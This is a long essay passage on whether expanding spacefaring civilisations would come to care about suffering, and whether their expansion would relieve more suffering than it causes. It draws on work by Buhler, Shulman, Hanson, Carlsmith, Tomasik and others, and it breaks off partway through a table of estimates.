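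Aid is an imperfect measure of generosity. It leaves out private gifts, and governments have strategic reasons for much of what they give. In 2025 Ukraine received $44.9 billion from the donor countries and the institutions of the European Union, compared with $28.1 billion for all the least developed countries combined. The donor countries also spent 13 per cent of total aid on hosting refugees at home.

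Political decisions also change aid much faster than changes in wealth do. Aid fell by 23.1 per cent in 2025, the largest drop on record, while economic growth was 1.7 per cent. The United States accounted for three quarters of the fall. *Aid is shrinking* (Otterstedt and De Fraia, 2026) cites a projection of a further 6.9 per cent fall this year. Meanwhile, rich countries spend on average about a fifth of their national income on pensions, health care and other help for their own residents, most of whom can vote.

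### Freedom, reciprocity and the moral circle

Welzel and Inglehart (2013) argue in *Evolution, Empowerment and Emancipation* that when technology gives ordinary people more money, education and contact with others, freedom becomes more useful to them because they can do more with it. They then come to value freedom for everyone ("emancipative values") and demand laws that guarantee it. Consistent with this, people in prosperous societies tend to hold such values more strongly. Welzel and Inglehart add that the process is not inevitable and that shocks can reverse it.

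Prosperity and freedom may also have a common origin. Welzel and Inglehart think both took hold first in cool, rainy regions, where nobody could control everyone else's water, so rulers had to bargain with their subjects. If they are right, comparing rich and poor countries overstates the effect of wealth itself.

Emancipative values spread through reciprocity. People more readily support the freedom of those who support theirs, and are more likely to do so when both sides have the means to use that freedom. This explains why slaves, workers and women won rights as they gained education and income, but it gives much less reason to expect help for chickens, which cannot reciprocate. The explanation also assumes that technology enriches ordinary people. If a few people owned everything, including the machines, these values might never begin to spread.

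A more hopeful reading is that the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests people take into account, has been expanding throughout history. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that its expansion to animals may well end animal farming, though they note that meat consumption per person has risen for more than fifty years. The two trends are compatible, because the circle's expansion may show in laws and opinions but not in what people eat. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and since then people there have come to treat pets better and to eat far more chickens.

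Anthis gives arguments on both sides. Stated values have improved along with behaviour, which may make moral progress more durable than a change in habits alone. But most of this progress has benefited a narrow range of beings, and people had selfish reasons for some of it, such as the larger workforce that comes with wider rights. Many people in the past would dislike the morality that replaced theirs, so calling the change progress partly reflects our own standards.

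### What wealth allows and what campaigns achieve

Wealth lets a society afford a reform, but somebody usually has to demand it. The European Union banned the barest cages for laying hens from 2012, while much of the United States still allows them, although Americans have higher average incomes. Income can't explain that difference, but campaigns and political institutions are plausible explanations. However, *Determinants of Animal Protection Policy* notes that most of the evidence about the causes of these policies is anecdotal. Campaigners also tend to choose places where they expect to win, so a campaign may have done less to bring about a law than it seems.

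Olsson and Alexandrie cite surveys from several countries in which most people say that animal welfare should count for its own sake in public decisions. Respondents give up nothing by saying so, and most of them buy meat. The surveys also don't show whether people would interfere with nature.

How people already treat wild animals is more informative. European governments have dropped vaccine baits from aircraft for decades and eliminated rabies from foxes across most of western Europe. This spares foxes a horrible death and shows that people can prevent a disease in wild animals over a very large area. But the governments did it to protect humans, pets and livestock. Many people also pay to rescue injured birds and hedgehogs, so some care about wild animals even when humans don't benefit, though this concern rarely extends to the far more numerous animals that starve soon after birth.

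People's largest effect on wild animals may have been unintended. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point to a long decline in wild animal populations as humans have taken over land. If most of these animals' lives were bad, the decline may have prevented more suffering than all deliberate rescues combined, but it is little evidence of how much people care about suffering.

### From one civilisation to a far more capable one

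Data from many countries provide little evidence about civilisations in general, because the countries share a species, trade with one another and copy each other's inventions and laws. Statisticians estimate the number of independent cases equivalent to n related ones as n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the correlation between them. If r is 0.5, the 79 countries in the study of animal protein are equivalent to about two independent ones. For claims about civilisations in general, r is effectively 1, because every country belongs to the same civilisation.

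One case can still shift our expectations slightly. Suppose we think it equally likely that 80 per cent of civilisations become kinder to outsiders as they grow and that only 40 per cent do. Observing one that clearly became kinder would raise the probability of the first view from 50 to 67 per cent. Humanity's record is mixed, so it should shift our expectations less.

Whether the human case is good or bad on balance depends on how much each animal counts. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled today's humans, farmed animals and wild animals being spread into space. The result was good on balance when they weighted each being by its number of neurons, but bad when they used the square root of that number. An animal with a ten-thousandth of a human's neurons counts for a ten-thousandth of a human under the first method and a hundredth under the second, and there are enough small animals for this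 difference to reverse the result.

The historical record is also very short. Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare 200 years of industry with the perhaps 500 million years still to come on Earth, and suspect that people who made such forecasts in the past would have got them wrong. Energy use has grown thirtyfold since 1800, but a civilisation that captured all the Sun's output would have about 20 trillion times as much energy as we use now. Trends fitted to the growth since 1800 cannot safely be extended that far.

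The causes of a historical trend may be a better guide to other civilisations than the trend itself. Anthis similarly argues that the historical record matters less the more reliably we can predict the future by reasoning about its causes. People have relieved suffering fastest when the sufferers, or others who loved them, could refuse, vote, rebel or pay. That mechanism does not depend on human biology, so a far more capable civilisation would probably spare its own members most pain. Digital workers who could strike might win protection as human workers did. If their makers designed them never to object, they would be more like the chickens, whose numbers grew because they were useful and could not resist.

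## Whether competition for space favours civilisations that ignore suffering

Even if most civilisations came to care about suffering, the ones with the most territory might not. Suppose 100 civilisations settle space, too far apart to interfere with each other. Ninety spread at a tenth of the speed of light and ten at half the speed of light. The volume a civilisation can reach grows with the cube of its speed, so each fast civilisation gets 125 times as much space as a slow one. The ten fast ones together hold 93 per cent of all settled space, so what they want determines how most of it is used.

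*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (Buhler, 2023) generalises this. Some values lead to more expansion than others, so, all else being equal, the civilisations and AI systems that control the most resources will tend to have values that favour expansion. An agent that wants to spread as an end in itself will probably take more territory than one that dislikes polluting space. Buhler regards the thesis as trivially true but is unsure how strong the effect is.

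### Selection within and between civilisations

Selection can happen between civilisations, as in the example of the 100 civilisations, but also inside one civilisation as its settlers spread. Hanson (1998) argues in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* that if nothing travels faster than light, selection may eventually determine how settlers at the frontier behave, including how long they stay at each stop and how many ships they send on.

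Suppose two groups of settlers from the same planet travel between stars 10 light years apart at half the speed of light, so each trip takes 20 years. One group spends 100 years at each star building new ships. The other spends 110, because it checks that its machines aren't suffering. After 1,000 stops, the first group has taken 120,000 years and the second 130,000, so the second group arrives 10,000 years later and finds the first already there. The group that cares about suffering is no longer at the frontier, even though nobody in either group has changed their mind about it.

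Buhler thinks there is much more room for selection within a civilisation than between civilisations, unless the civilisation locks in its values early. If it does, its settlers all keep the same values, and only selection between civilisations remains. He expects advanced AI to speed up selection within civilisations. He also uses Hanson's idea that people today live in a "dream time", when they can hold almost any values without being outcompeted, and doubts that settlers competing for space will have that freedom.

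One of Buhler's readers thought both effects were weak, because the people now trying to control advanced AI seem only somewhat more eager for power than average, and strong selection needs many different agents competing for a long time. Buhler replied that the race for space has not started, so we should not expect to see its effects yet. Another reader, Will Aldred, pointed out that AI could undo earlier selection. If civilisations often lose control of their AI systems, the goals that spread into space might be almost anything.

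The number of rounds also depends on how a civilisation travels. Settlers who cross the Milky Way star by star make thousands of stops, and a small delay at each one adds up. The probes that Armstrong and Sandberg describe would fly straight from the Sun to other galaxies, so slower settlers would have hardly any stops at which to fall behind.

### The disvalue penalty

In a later essay in the same series, Buhler argues that agents concerned about suffering are especially likely to lose this kind of race. He defines an agent's disvalue penalty as the amount of bad it would have to be responsible for to create as much good as it can, as the agent itself judges good and bad.

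His example has two groups competing for the same region. One has what he calls humane values, so it values things like pleasure and counts suffering as bad. The other group, the "positive utilitarians", also values pleasure but counts nothing as bad. The humane group expects that if it simply created as much value as possible, it would cause x units of suffering for every 10 units of value. Its penalty is therefore x/10. The positive utilitarians might cause just as much suffering, but their penalty is zero because they don't count it. The argument then runs as follows:

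1. Expanding gives a group more ways to create what it values, but also more ways to cause suffering, for example through wars or through useful programs that can feel pain.
2. A group that counts this suffering has a reason to spend time and resources on preventing it, or to ask whether it should expand at all.
3. A group that does not count it can start at once.
4. The second group therefore tends to get more territory.

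Buhler gives no value for x, but an invented one shows why the humane group might accept this loss. Suppose x is 2 and each group could settle 1,000 stars, creating 10 units of value at each. By its own count, the humane group would get 8 units per star, or 8,000 in total. If a long study of how to avoid suffering would reduce x to 0.5, each star would be worth 9.5 units to the group. It would then do better to study first as long as it still got at least 843 stars, since 843 × 9.5 is just over 8,000. It would therefore accept losing up to 157 stars to its rival. The positive utilitarians would give up no stars for the study because they would gain nothing from it.

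A group with a stronger aversion to suffering would give up more. If x were above 10, the group would consider careless expansion worse than staying at home. If it also could not lower x enough through study, it would never leave.

### Expanding first and caring later

One reply is that the humane group should take the territory first and address suffering afterwards. Christiano makes the general case for this in *Why might the future be good* (2013), arguing that natural selection does not favour selfishness as such, because altruists have as much reason as egoists to gather resources first.

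He thinks selfishness has done well in the past for two reasons that may not last. First, animals do not plan backwards from distant goals, so evolution gave them direct drives to eat and reproduce. Second, people pass on their values unreliably. Children disagree with their parents, and a charitable foundation has to hire staff whose own values gradually change what it does. If people can build machines that plan far ahead and copy their goals accurately, altruists and egoists will be able to compete by the same methods.

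Christiano concludes that selection will then favour patience. Suppose two investors both earn 5 per cent a year. One spends most of her return, so her wealth grows by 1 per cent a year, while the other spends less and hers grows by 4 per cent. Even if the patient investor starts with 1 per cent of their combined wealth, she will have half of it after about 157 years. Christiano thinks people's wishes about the distant future are more altruistic than their wishes about next year, so a world shaped by patient people should be more altruistic than ours.

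Tomasik accepts that some altruism could survive in this way but doubts that it would dominate. Companies and governments already plan strategically, and he can't see how thinking about the next million years would help anyone take power from them. Rich egoists can invest in AI as readily as altruists can, and they will be just as patient if they expect to live for billions of years. He expects altruism to remain a minority value, and much of today's altruism to disappear because it depends on emotions that competition may eliminate.

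He expects cooperation among the powerful to persist, but is unsure whether compassion for the powerless will. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest how cooperation might persist without compassion. Altruistic acts often helped early humans spread their own genes, especially in small tribes where everyone was closely related. Early humans often could not predict how much an act would help, so those who simply enjoyed helping had an advantage. Agents that plan well can calculate exactly how much they gain from cooperating, and would no longer need to enjoy helping.

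A reader of Christiano's essay objected that machines that plan far ahead and keep their values stable may be too inefficient to survive against cruder designs. Christiano answered that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it won an irreversible victory early on, such as by killing everyone else.

Selection for patience may also do less to reduce suffering than one might expect. Altruists who stop to relieve suffering will fall behind those who keep gathering resources. The surviving altruists would be those who can tolerate a great deal of suffering while they wait, and it's unclear whether they would ever decide to start helping.

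### Shulman's locusts

In 2012, Carl Shulman applied to space the idea of expanding first, and concluded that wanting to do good would hardly slow a civilisation's expansion. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can do what the Locusts do until their ships reach the most distant galaxies, and only then start creating happy lives.

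Their ships would have to carry instructions for this last step, but any probe that can settle a galaxy would already carry an AI system, star maps and a vast technical library. Shulman thought the instructions might add a billionth to this data and, since the data would be a small part of the ship's mass, slow the ship by perhaps a trillionth. After 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or less than four days at close to the speed of light. Accidents and the uneven spacing of the stars would affect arrival times far more.

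If a group expands only a tiny fraction slower than its rival, then in the direction leading away from the rival it will run out of reachable galaxies long before it is overtaken. Suppose the two homes are a distance D apart and the rival is faster by a fraction ε. In that direction, the slower group starts with a lead of D and loses ε light years of it for every light year it travels, so the rival overtakes it after D/ε light years. Even a tiny disadvantage would therefore be decisive if space were infinite. But with homes 10 light years apart and Shulman's trillionth for ε, the slower group would keep its lead for 10 trillion light years, about 600 times the radius of the affectable universe.

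This margin is smaller than it looks. If ε were a billionth, the rival would overtake after 10 billion light years, which is within reach. If the civilisations started a billion light years apart, overtaking would take 100 billion light years even with a 1 per cent speed difference. The finite size of the reachable universe therefore protects distant civilisations very well, but it protects close neighbours only if the loss of speed is minute.

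Shulman also considered the waste that Hanson's title refers to, in which locusts might take apart whole solar systems to make the ships at the frontier slightly faster. The Eudaimonians would do the same as long as it gained them more than it used up, and would stop as the unclaimed galaxies ran out. Hanson agreed that patient settlers could keep a large share if they held enough of the early frontier, but said they would need a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that self-control is easier to program into a probe than to find in a human.

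This kind of reply assumes strategy-stealing, the idea that agents with good values face no inherent disadvantage because they can copy whatever strategy works for their rivals. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith (2025) thinks this assumption may well be false. A Locust might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster, which makes no sense for anyone who wants to use the galaxy. Two groups that both want to use it could agree not to burn it, but the Locusts would refuse because they want to burn it.

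Carlsmith concedes that it is slightly unfair to pick whichever possible values would do best in a race. Real competition might never produce a pure Locust. But Carlsmith also lists more ordinary disadvantages. The winning strategy might cause suffering that only one side minds, or the less cautious side might gain time by not thinking about what it is doing.

### Why Buhler thinks caution cannot wait

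Both of Shulman's civilisations are eager to expand, and neither worries about the harm it might do on the way. His Eudaimonians are therefore closer to Buhler's positive utilitarians than to the humane group. Buhler accepts that a civilisation can put off deciding how to create happy minds, but he gives several reasons why it can't put off preventing suffering in the same way:

- It has to work out how to avoid terrible conflicts before it meets other powerful agents.
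- Some programs or simulations that help with expansion might suffer, so it has to find out which ones before it uses them.
- If its values drift or somebody tampers with them, the result could be far worse than the loss of its territory. Pleasure and suffering are similar enough that a machine which slightly misunderstood its goal might create the wrong one.
- People who care about suffering are often doubtful about settling space at all, and they may worry more about suffering they cause than about suffering they fail to prevent.

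Buhler says that any one of these would be enough to support his general claim, but they differ in strength. Positive utilitarians also have a reason to avoid wars, because wars destroy things they value. Shulman wrote that probes would consist mostly of engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for computing. If so, the suffering of programs during the journey might be small compared with the suffering the civilisation could later prevent, and a humane group might reluctantly accept it.

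Any group with a goal to protect has reason to worry about its values drifting, and checking digital copies for errors takes few resources. But the humane group has more reason to worry, because a slight change to its goal could produce agony, whereas a slight change to a Locust would just make it slower. The humane group would probably test its machines for longer before launching them.

Doubt about settling space could have the largest effect. A group that delays for a thousand years may still get nearly half the galaxies, as the calculation below shows, but a group that stays at home gets none. Anyone who wants to reduce suffering in distant galaxies has to go there or persuade those who do.

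Careful people could join the reckless group and press for safeguards from within. Buhler expects this to fail gradually. The careful members would slow the project down, so the others would push them out or ignore them, and only those who did not press very hard would stay.

One of his readers asked how many routes lead to the most advanced technology. A civilisation that refuses to create programs that suffer will fall behind permanently if every route involves creating them, but it can take another route if some do not. Nobody knows which is true, though West's doubt that sorting programs suffer gives a little hope that some routes are harmless.

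Some people also argue that decent values help a civilisation compete. Another reader cites the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that a society can keep gaining knowledge only if it tolerates criticism and corrects its mistakes. Such a society might correct its moral mistakes too. But people can welcome criticism of their engineering and still ignore moral concerns, such as the suffering of hatchlings.

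### What a delay of a thousand years would cost

A rule against creating suffering is also just data, so once somebody has written it, a ship can carry it as cheaply as the Eudaimonians' plans. Much of the cost of caution is therefore the time it takes to write and test the rule before launch. To illustrate how much territory this costs, suppose that a careful civilisation sets out a thousand years after a careless one. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

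- Both travel at half the speed of light and keep up that speed.
- Each keeps whatever it reaches first, and neither attacks the other.
- Their technology is otherwise equal, and nobody else is nearby.

By the time the careful civilisation starts, the careless one has travelled vT = 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 light years. Both reach the border at the same moment, so the careless civilisation has travelled 500 light years further. On the straight line between the two homes, their distances from the border add up to D. The careless side therefore gets (D + 500)/2 light years of the line and the careful side gets (D − 500)/2, which puts the border 250 light years from the middle.

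The expansion of the universe hardly changes this. According to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, the distance a ship covers on a fixed map of the galaxies is ∫ v/a(t) dt, where a(t) is the size of the universe at time t relative to today. Once both civilisations are travelling, they cover the same distance on this map in the same time, so the lead stays at the 500 light years gained in the first thousand years, when a(t) barely changes.

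Away from the straight line, the border curves around the late starter. If the region they are competing for is much larger than the distance between them, the late starter's share of it is roughly ½ − vT/2D. For example:

| Distance between homes (light years) | Shift of the border (light years) | Late starter's share |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | No border forms | 0 per cent |
| 10,000 | 250 | 47.5 per cent |
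| 1 million | 250 | 49.975 per cent |
| 1 billion | 250 | 49.999975 per cent |

If two civilisations are 400 light years apart and the careful one waits a thousand years before launching, the careless one's ships arrive after 800 years, before the careful one has launched anything. If they are a billion light years apart, the same delay barely changes the careful civilisation's share of the space between them, and 20 million years of preparation would reduce that share by only about half a percentage point.

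A civilisation that spent the thousand-year delay improving its engines as well as its ethics could even overtake a rival that had stopped improving its own engines. At half the speed of light, a trip of a billion light years takes 2 billion years, so ships that were faster by one part in a million would arrive 2,000 years sooner. But a reader of *To reduce astronomical waste* points out that waiting works best for a civilisation with no rivals. Even if the later ships overtake the earlier ones, rivals will already have taken the space around home.

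Natural head starts could be far longer than any delay a civilisation accepted for ethical reasons. If astronomers saw a civilisation spreading a billion light years away, its light would have left a billion years earlier, so it would have a head start of at least that long. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson 2016) finds that almost any plausible sighting of this kind would limit the observers' own expansion to some extent. An ethical delay of another thousand years would add little to that loss.

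A delay that recurs at every stop slows expansion much more than a single delay before launch. The careful settlers who spent 110 years at each star fell another ten years behind at every stop, which lowered their effective speed by about 8 per cent. Careful groups would do better to resolve difficult moral questions before they leave, and to give their ships rules that take no time to apply.

### Close rivals, defence and the end of the race

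When rivals start from the same planet, distance does not protect the slower one. If both groups travel equally fast, the one that leaves a thousand years earlier will reach every star first, except where accidents cause its ships long delays. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) concludes that when two groups of one species race for the universe and can see what the other is doing, the group with more resources shuts the other out completely. He also finds that expanding slowly nearby can be worthwhile, because it provides the resources for fast expansion later.

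If whoever first captures the Sun's energy gains a decisive advantage, the race might therefore be over before any ship leaves the solar system, as a commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* also expects. Even a delay of a few years might then matter. A group that wanted a thousand years to think would need an agreement that made everyone else wait too.

If one power wins early, it ends most of the selection within its civilisation. The values that spread would be those of whoever happened to win, and they might have been through little selection. The winner can also forbid the waste that competition would cause and launch its ships when it is ready. A comment on *Relativistic Colonization* contrasts a single power that settles the universe very efficiently with rivals whose probes use up most of the resources in competition. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think future generations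 may well coordinate to stop the selection if they stand to lose a lot from it.

Stopping the race is itself risky. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require limits on Locust-like values, but that the power to enforce such limits could produce tyranny or a society that never learns anything new. A government on Earth also could not restrain Locusts from elsewhere, though Carlsmith suspects life is so rare that we will never meet any.

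Where several powers remain, a lot depends on whether they can hold what they take. One of Carlsmith's readers puts the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80 per cent. Attackers have to use a lot of resources to travel so far, so an owner could protect a star system with a small part of its resources. But the reader adds that the most efficient large structures might be easy to hit because they can't dodge. There may also be ways to destroy a whole region of space without conquering it.

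With strong defences, a careful group could keep its share and use the rest of its resources to relieve suffering. But strong defences would also make early losses permanent. If the careless group reached the turtles' planet first and wanted to keep it as a wilderness, nobody who arrived a thousand years later could overrule it. With weak defences, the careful group might take the planet back, but it would have to keep up with its rivals' weapons for as long as it had rivals, and any resources it used to relieve suffering would leave fewer for defending itself.

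### If the effect is weak

Even a weak selection effect means that the civilisations with the most resources are not a random sample. Suppose that half of all civilisations care about suffering, and that caution leaves each of them with 10 per cent less territory than it would otherwise have had. They would still hold about 47 per cent of all settled space. Assuming that they held half would be slightly too optimistic, but concluding that large civilisations do not care at all would be a much worse mistake.

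The caring civilisations' share would fall to 1 per cent only if caution made them lose about 99 per cent of their territory. A single delay before launch would not take that much from civilisations millions of light years apart. A loss that large could happen if most caring civilisations refused to expand, or if careful and careless groups left from the same world and the careless ones went first. Buhler's argument is therefore stronger as a warning about what may happen within one civilisation than as a forecast about civilisations that start far apart.

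The thesis also concerns who holds territory, and suffering would not necessarily rise in proportion to the territory lost by those who care about it. One of Buhler's readers suggested that stronger selection would leave fewer resources with agents who care about suffering, and so reduce the risk of conflicts that cause suffering on a vast scale. Buhler agreed, as long as the winners were indifferent to suffering and had not come to value it. But he added that indifferent winners could still cause suffering by accident or as a side effect of their projects, and nobody with power would then have a reason to stop them.

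## Whether an expanding civilisation would relieve more suffering than it caused

Even a civilisation that cares about suffering and wins a large territory may leave more suffering in the universe than if it had stayed at home. Whether it does depends on

balance = expected suffering relieved − expected suffering caused.

The suffering relieved is suffering that would have happened without the expansion, like that of the hatchlings on the turtles' planet, and the suffering caused is suffering that would not have, whether or not anybody intended it. Comparing the two leaves out happiness, so a symmetric view may approve of an expansion that causes more suffering than it relieves. One classical utilitarian put the chance that colonising space would increase suffering at 99 per cent, and the chance that it would create more suffering than happiness at 1 per cent. These figures are consistent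 with each other, though he later withdrew both.

Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space*, calls it trivially true that colonisation would increase suffering, because it would add a great many beings able to suffer and hardly any life is free of suffering. This follows only if there is little suffering elsewhere to relieve. A civilisation that added a trillion mostly happy beings and rescued a trillion miserable ones could easily relieve more suffering than it caused.

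### Tomasik's paired mechanisms

Tomasik lists ways in which expansion might reduce suffering, and argues that most of them have a counterpart that would increase it at least as much:

| | How expansion could reduce suffering | How it could increase suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | Probes relieve animals on other planets | People bring wildlife to planets that had none |
| Simulations | Humans persuade aliens to run more humane ones | Humans run their own simulations of nature or war |
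| Programs that feel pain | Humans persuade aliens to redesign them | Humans run them in vast numbers because they are useful |
| The unforeseen | Later generations find a new way to relieve suffering | Later generations find a new source of power and use it to create more minds |

On wildlife, he points out that we know Earth's animals can suffer but don't know whether alien life can. More planets can probably support life than already have it, and a capsule of microbes is easier to send than a probe that can redesign an ecosystem. Humans would also tend to simulate minds like their own, which are more likely to be sentient than whatever aliens simulate.

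His estimate of about a 70 per cent chance that suffering would rise assumes that humans or their descendants colonise space. It excludes happiness and any concessions that people worried about suffering might win by bargaining with the colonisers. The estimate rests on his judgement of the pairs above, and he offers it only as the number he would give if pressed.

The estimate doesn't show whether colonisation would reduce suffering on average, because it gives the chance that suffering rises but not the amount. If colonisation reduced suffering by an average of G in the favourable 30 per cent of cases and increased it by an average of L in the other 70 per cent, the expected reduction would be 0.3G − 0.7L. This is positive if G is more than about 2.3 times L.

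Tomasik's point about energy suggests that L is the larger of the two. Photosynthesis on Earth captures very roughly 100 trillion watts, while the Sun puts out about 4 trillion times as much. If a civilisation ran computers on all of the Sun's output, and each watt produced only a trillionth of the suffering that a watt produces in nature, the computers would still contain about four times as much suffering as Earth's biosphere. Tomasik therefore expects expansion to increase suffering even if every planet within reach had suffering wildlife and the civilisation was committed to relieving it.

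That seems too pessimistic about such a committed civilisation. People who cared enough to rescue alien animals everywhere would presumably also try to prevent suffering in their own computers, though they might fail because they could not be sure which programs suffer.

### Seeding and terraforming planets

Directed panspermia means deliberately sending microbes to other planets to start life there. Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel proposed it in 1973 as a possible origin of life on Earth. They calculated that a rocket travelling at a thousandth of the speed of light could reach other parts of the galaxy within 100 million years, as Tomasik (2014) explains in *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering*. Bacteria could probably survive the journey frozen to near absolute zero, but mice might not. *Space ethics to test directed panspermia* (2014) considers seeding planets with microbes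 far more feasible than sending people to colonise them.

Some people want to send life to other planets. *SETI in vivo* (2017) cites proposals going back to 1979 and notes that the senders would expect no benefit, so their only motive would be that they value life. Michael Mautner, one of the proposers, would maximise the mass of living matter multiplied by how long it lasts, in kilogram-years. By that measure, a tonne of starving animals is worth as much as a tonne of contented ones, although Mautner adds that the quality of life matters too. Claudius Gros, who proposed a "Genesis Project" to do this, says that life is beautiful and deserves a chance to flourish even if we never see the result.

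Microbes presumably do not suffer, and life on Earth took about 3 billion years to produce animals. Crick and Orgel also thought that many target planets would have atmospheres unsuitable for higher forms of life from Earth. Much of the seeding might therefore never lead to suffering. But where it did, the senders would probably be long gone, and the suffering could multiply. *SETI in vivo* describes intelligent species evolving on seeded planets and sending out seeds of their own. If each seeding civilisation led on average to more than one other, their number would grow until they ran out of planets.

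Terraforming, which means changing a planet's atmosphere and climate to make it habitable, could bring animals there much sooner. Settlers on Mars would have practical reasons to start, because a thicker atmosphere would block cosmic rays, make flight easier and reduce the need for pressure suits. But terraforming would take at least thousands of years, and Tomasik expects digital minds, which don't need air, to arrive long before it is finished.

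Expansion could also go wrong for people. Gottlieb discusses an example by Marko Kovic in which 10 billion people live on Earth about as well as today, 2 billion on Venus have chronic breathing problems after a failed terraforming, and 500,000 on Mars have diseased muscles and bones. Gottlieb answers that, on most reasonable moral theories, this is better than leaving the planets empty as long as the settlers' lives are worth living. Even so, the settlers' illnesses would add to total suffering. Expansion might reduce the suffering of farm animals, because Gottlieb expects space settlers to develop meat grown without animals, since keeping cows, pigs and chickens in a colony would be impractical. Fish and insects would be easier to keep because they need much less room.

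### Digital minds as tools and background

Digital minds might suffer less than animals by default, because evolution favoured intense pain for reasons that would not apply to a designer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give several, which they attribute to Carl Shulman. An animal escapes from pain as fast as it can but prolongs pleasure, so pain has to be stronger to teach as much in less time. One injury can also prevent an animal from ever having more offspring, while no single meal can improve its prospects nearly as much. Pleasures also fade, because an animal that never tired of eating would neglect everything else.

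None of this applies to minds designed for a task. But we have no experience of such minds, and some useful ones might need something like pain. Tomasik worries about reinforcement learners, programs that learn from rewards and penalties. Scientists exploring possible kinds of mind might simulate decillions of these programs (a decillion is 10³³), and some might be aware enough to feel the penalties.

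He also imagines a virtual living room in which a simulated fly, included only to make the room look real, is caught in a spider's web or burns itself on a lamp. If its brain is detailed enough to feel pain, it suffers even though nobody wants it to and probably nobody is looking. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* makes a similar point about whole civilisations. With vastly more minds than have existed so far, suffering could multiply without any disaster, just because things did not go well enough.

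The number of rescues needed to make up for this depends on which animals count. The star in the earlier example supports 10²⁵ minds, one in a billion of which suffers, so it has 10¹⁶ sufferers. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite estimates that Earth has about 10,000 vertebrates for every human, or some 8 × 10¹³. If all of them were suffering and each counted equally, a civilisation would have to rescue the vertebrates of 125 Earths to offset that one star. But there are also between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders per human. If these count equally too, rescuing a single Earth would offset between 80 and 8,000 such stars.

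Some agents might also design minds to suffer, out of sadism or to blackmail others. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think a mind built for intense experience could produce orders of magnitude more of it from the same resources than one built for work. They expect other agents to build minds for bliss, but this would not relieve anyone's suffering, so it doesn't improve the balance between suffering relieved and suffering caused.

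### War between colonies

Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) discusses an argument by Phil Torres that space colonisation would lead to catastrophic wars. Settlers on distant worlds would evolve into many species, each with its own culture, politics and religion. No government could keep the peace among them, so each would live in fear of the others, as Hobbes thought people would without a state. Torres concludes that any delay in colonising space is highly desirable, and the longer the better. In *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* (2018), Torres adds that colonisation could raise the risk of human extinction, which many people hope it will lower.

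The claim about government is plausible. Gottlieb cites Kevin Kohler, who looked at the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires and suggested that a government can't work well if a message takes more than about three months to arrive. Light takes a few minutes to reach Mars but 4.2 years to reach the nearest star, so every star system would probably have to govern itself.

Ćirković (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, doubts that self-governing systems would fight. He has three main replies:

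1. Aggression comes from natural selection, and minds that no longer evolve biologically would leave it behind.
2. Interstellar war would hardly ever pay. Defenders would have an overwhelming advantage and could destroy whatever the attackers wanted, while billions of undefended stars would be free to take.
3. The argument proves too much. Technology will make people more diverse on Earth as well, and there they can reach their enemies far more easily, so Torres's reasoning would justify suppressing diversity everywhere.

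He also rejects Torres's suggestion that future weapons might destroy whole galaxies. Pulling apart the stars of the Milky Way would require the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns, and would take tens of millions of years.

The first reply conflicts with Ćirković's argument, elsewhere in the same paper, that a machine devoted to making spaceships would soon defeat one devoted to making paperclips and would fill the universe with its own values. If he is right, competition can still favour aggressive minds after biology has stopped mattering. The second reply holds for enemies who want resources, but not for those who only want to destroy. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* describes a single self-copying probe, programmed to attack every planet with signs of technology, that eventually sterilises a galaxy. Its makers would not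 have to supply an army or occupy anything.

War may contribute less to the balance than Torres suggests, because destruction does not always involve much suffering. Gottlieb points out that a sudden and total extinction would not be a suffering catastrophe for those who died. A long stand-off between two colonies could cause more suffering, even if they never fought. Tomasik thinks rival AI systems might plan for war by simulating huge numbers of possible battles in detail, and the simulated fighters might be able to suffer.

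### Whether there is anyone to rescue

Our own existence is weak evidence of how common life is, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet with life, however rare such planets are. Ćirković thinks advances in astrobiology support a cautious belief that life and intelligence are fairly common where conditions allow. But rescuers can help only if they reach planets while animals, or something like them, are alive there.

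A rough calculation for the Milky Way shows how uncertain the number of planets with animals is. Animals have existed on Earth for about 600 million years, and the planet may stay habitable for another billion. A planet just like Earth would therefore have animals for at most 1.6 billion of its 5.5 billion years, or 29 per cent of the time. If life begins on one in 1,000 of the galaxy's roughly 300 million habitable planets, and one in 100 of those produces animals, then about 870 planets have animals at any given time. If life begins on only one habitable planet in a billion, the galaxy probably has no animals beyond Earth to rescue.

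Seeding is also a bigger danger relative to rescue when few planets have animals, because fewer seeded planets are then enough to outweigh every possible rescue. A civilisation that rescued all 870 planets with animals would cancel out the benefit if it, or some group within it, filled another 870 of the 300 million with similar wildlife.

### The 40 to 1 estimate

Brauner and Grosse-Holz try to put numbers on the balance in a footnote. They look at it from a view on which only bad things such as suffering matter, and they call their figures wild guesses:

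| Factor | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Chance that the universe already contains beings or things we would care about after reflection | 20 per cent |
| Share of altruistic resources that would then go to relieving existing harm | 25 per cent |
| Altruistic resources compared with anti-altruistic ones | 40 to 1 |
| Harm relieved or created per unit of resources | Equal |
| Effect of self-interested spending on what already exists | None on average |

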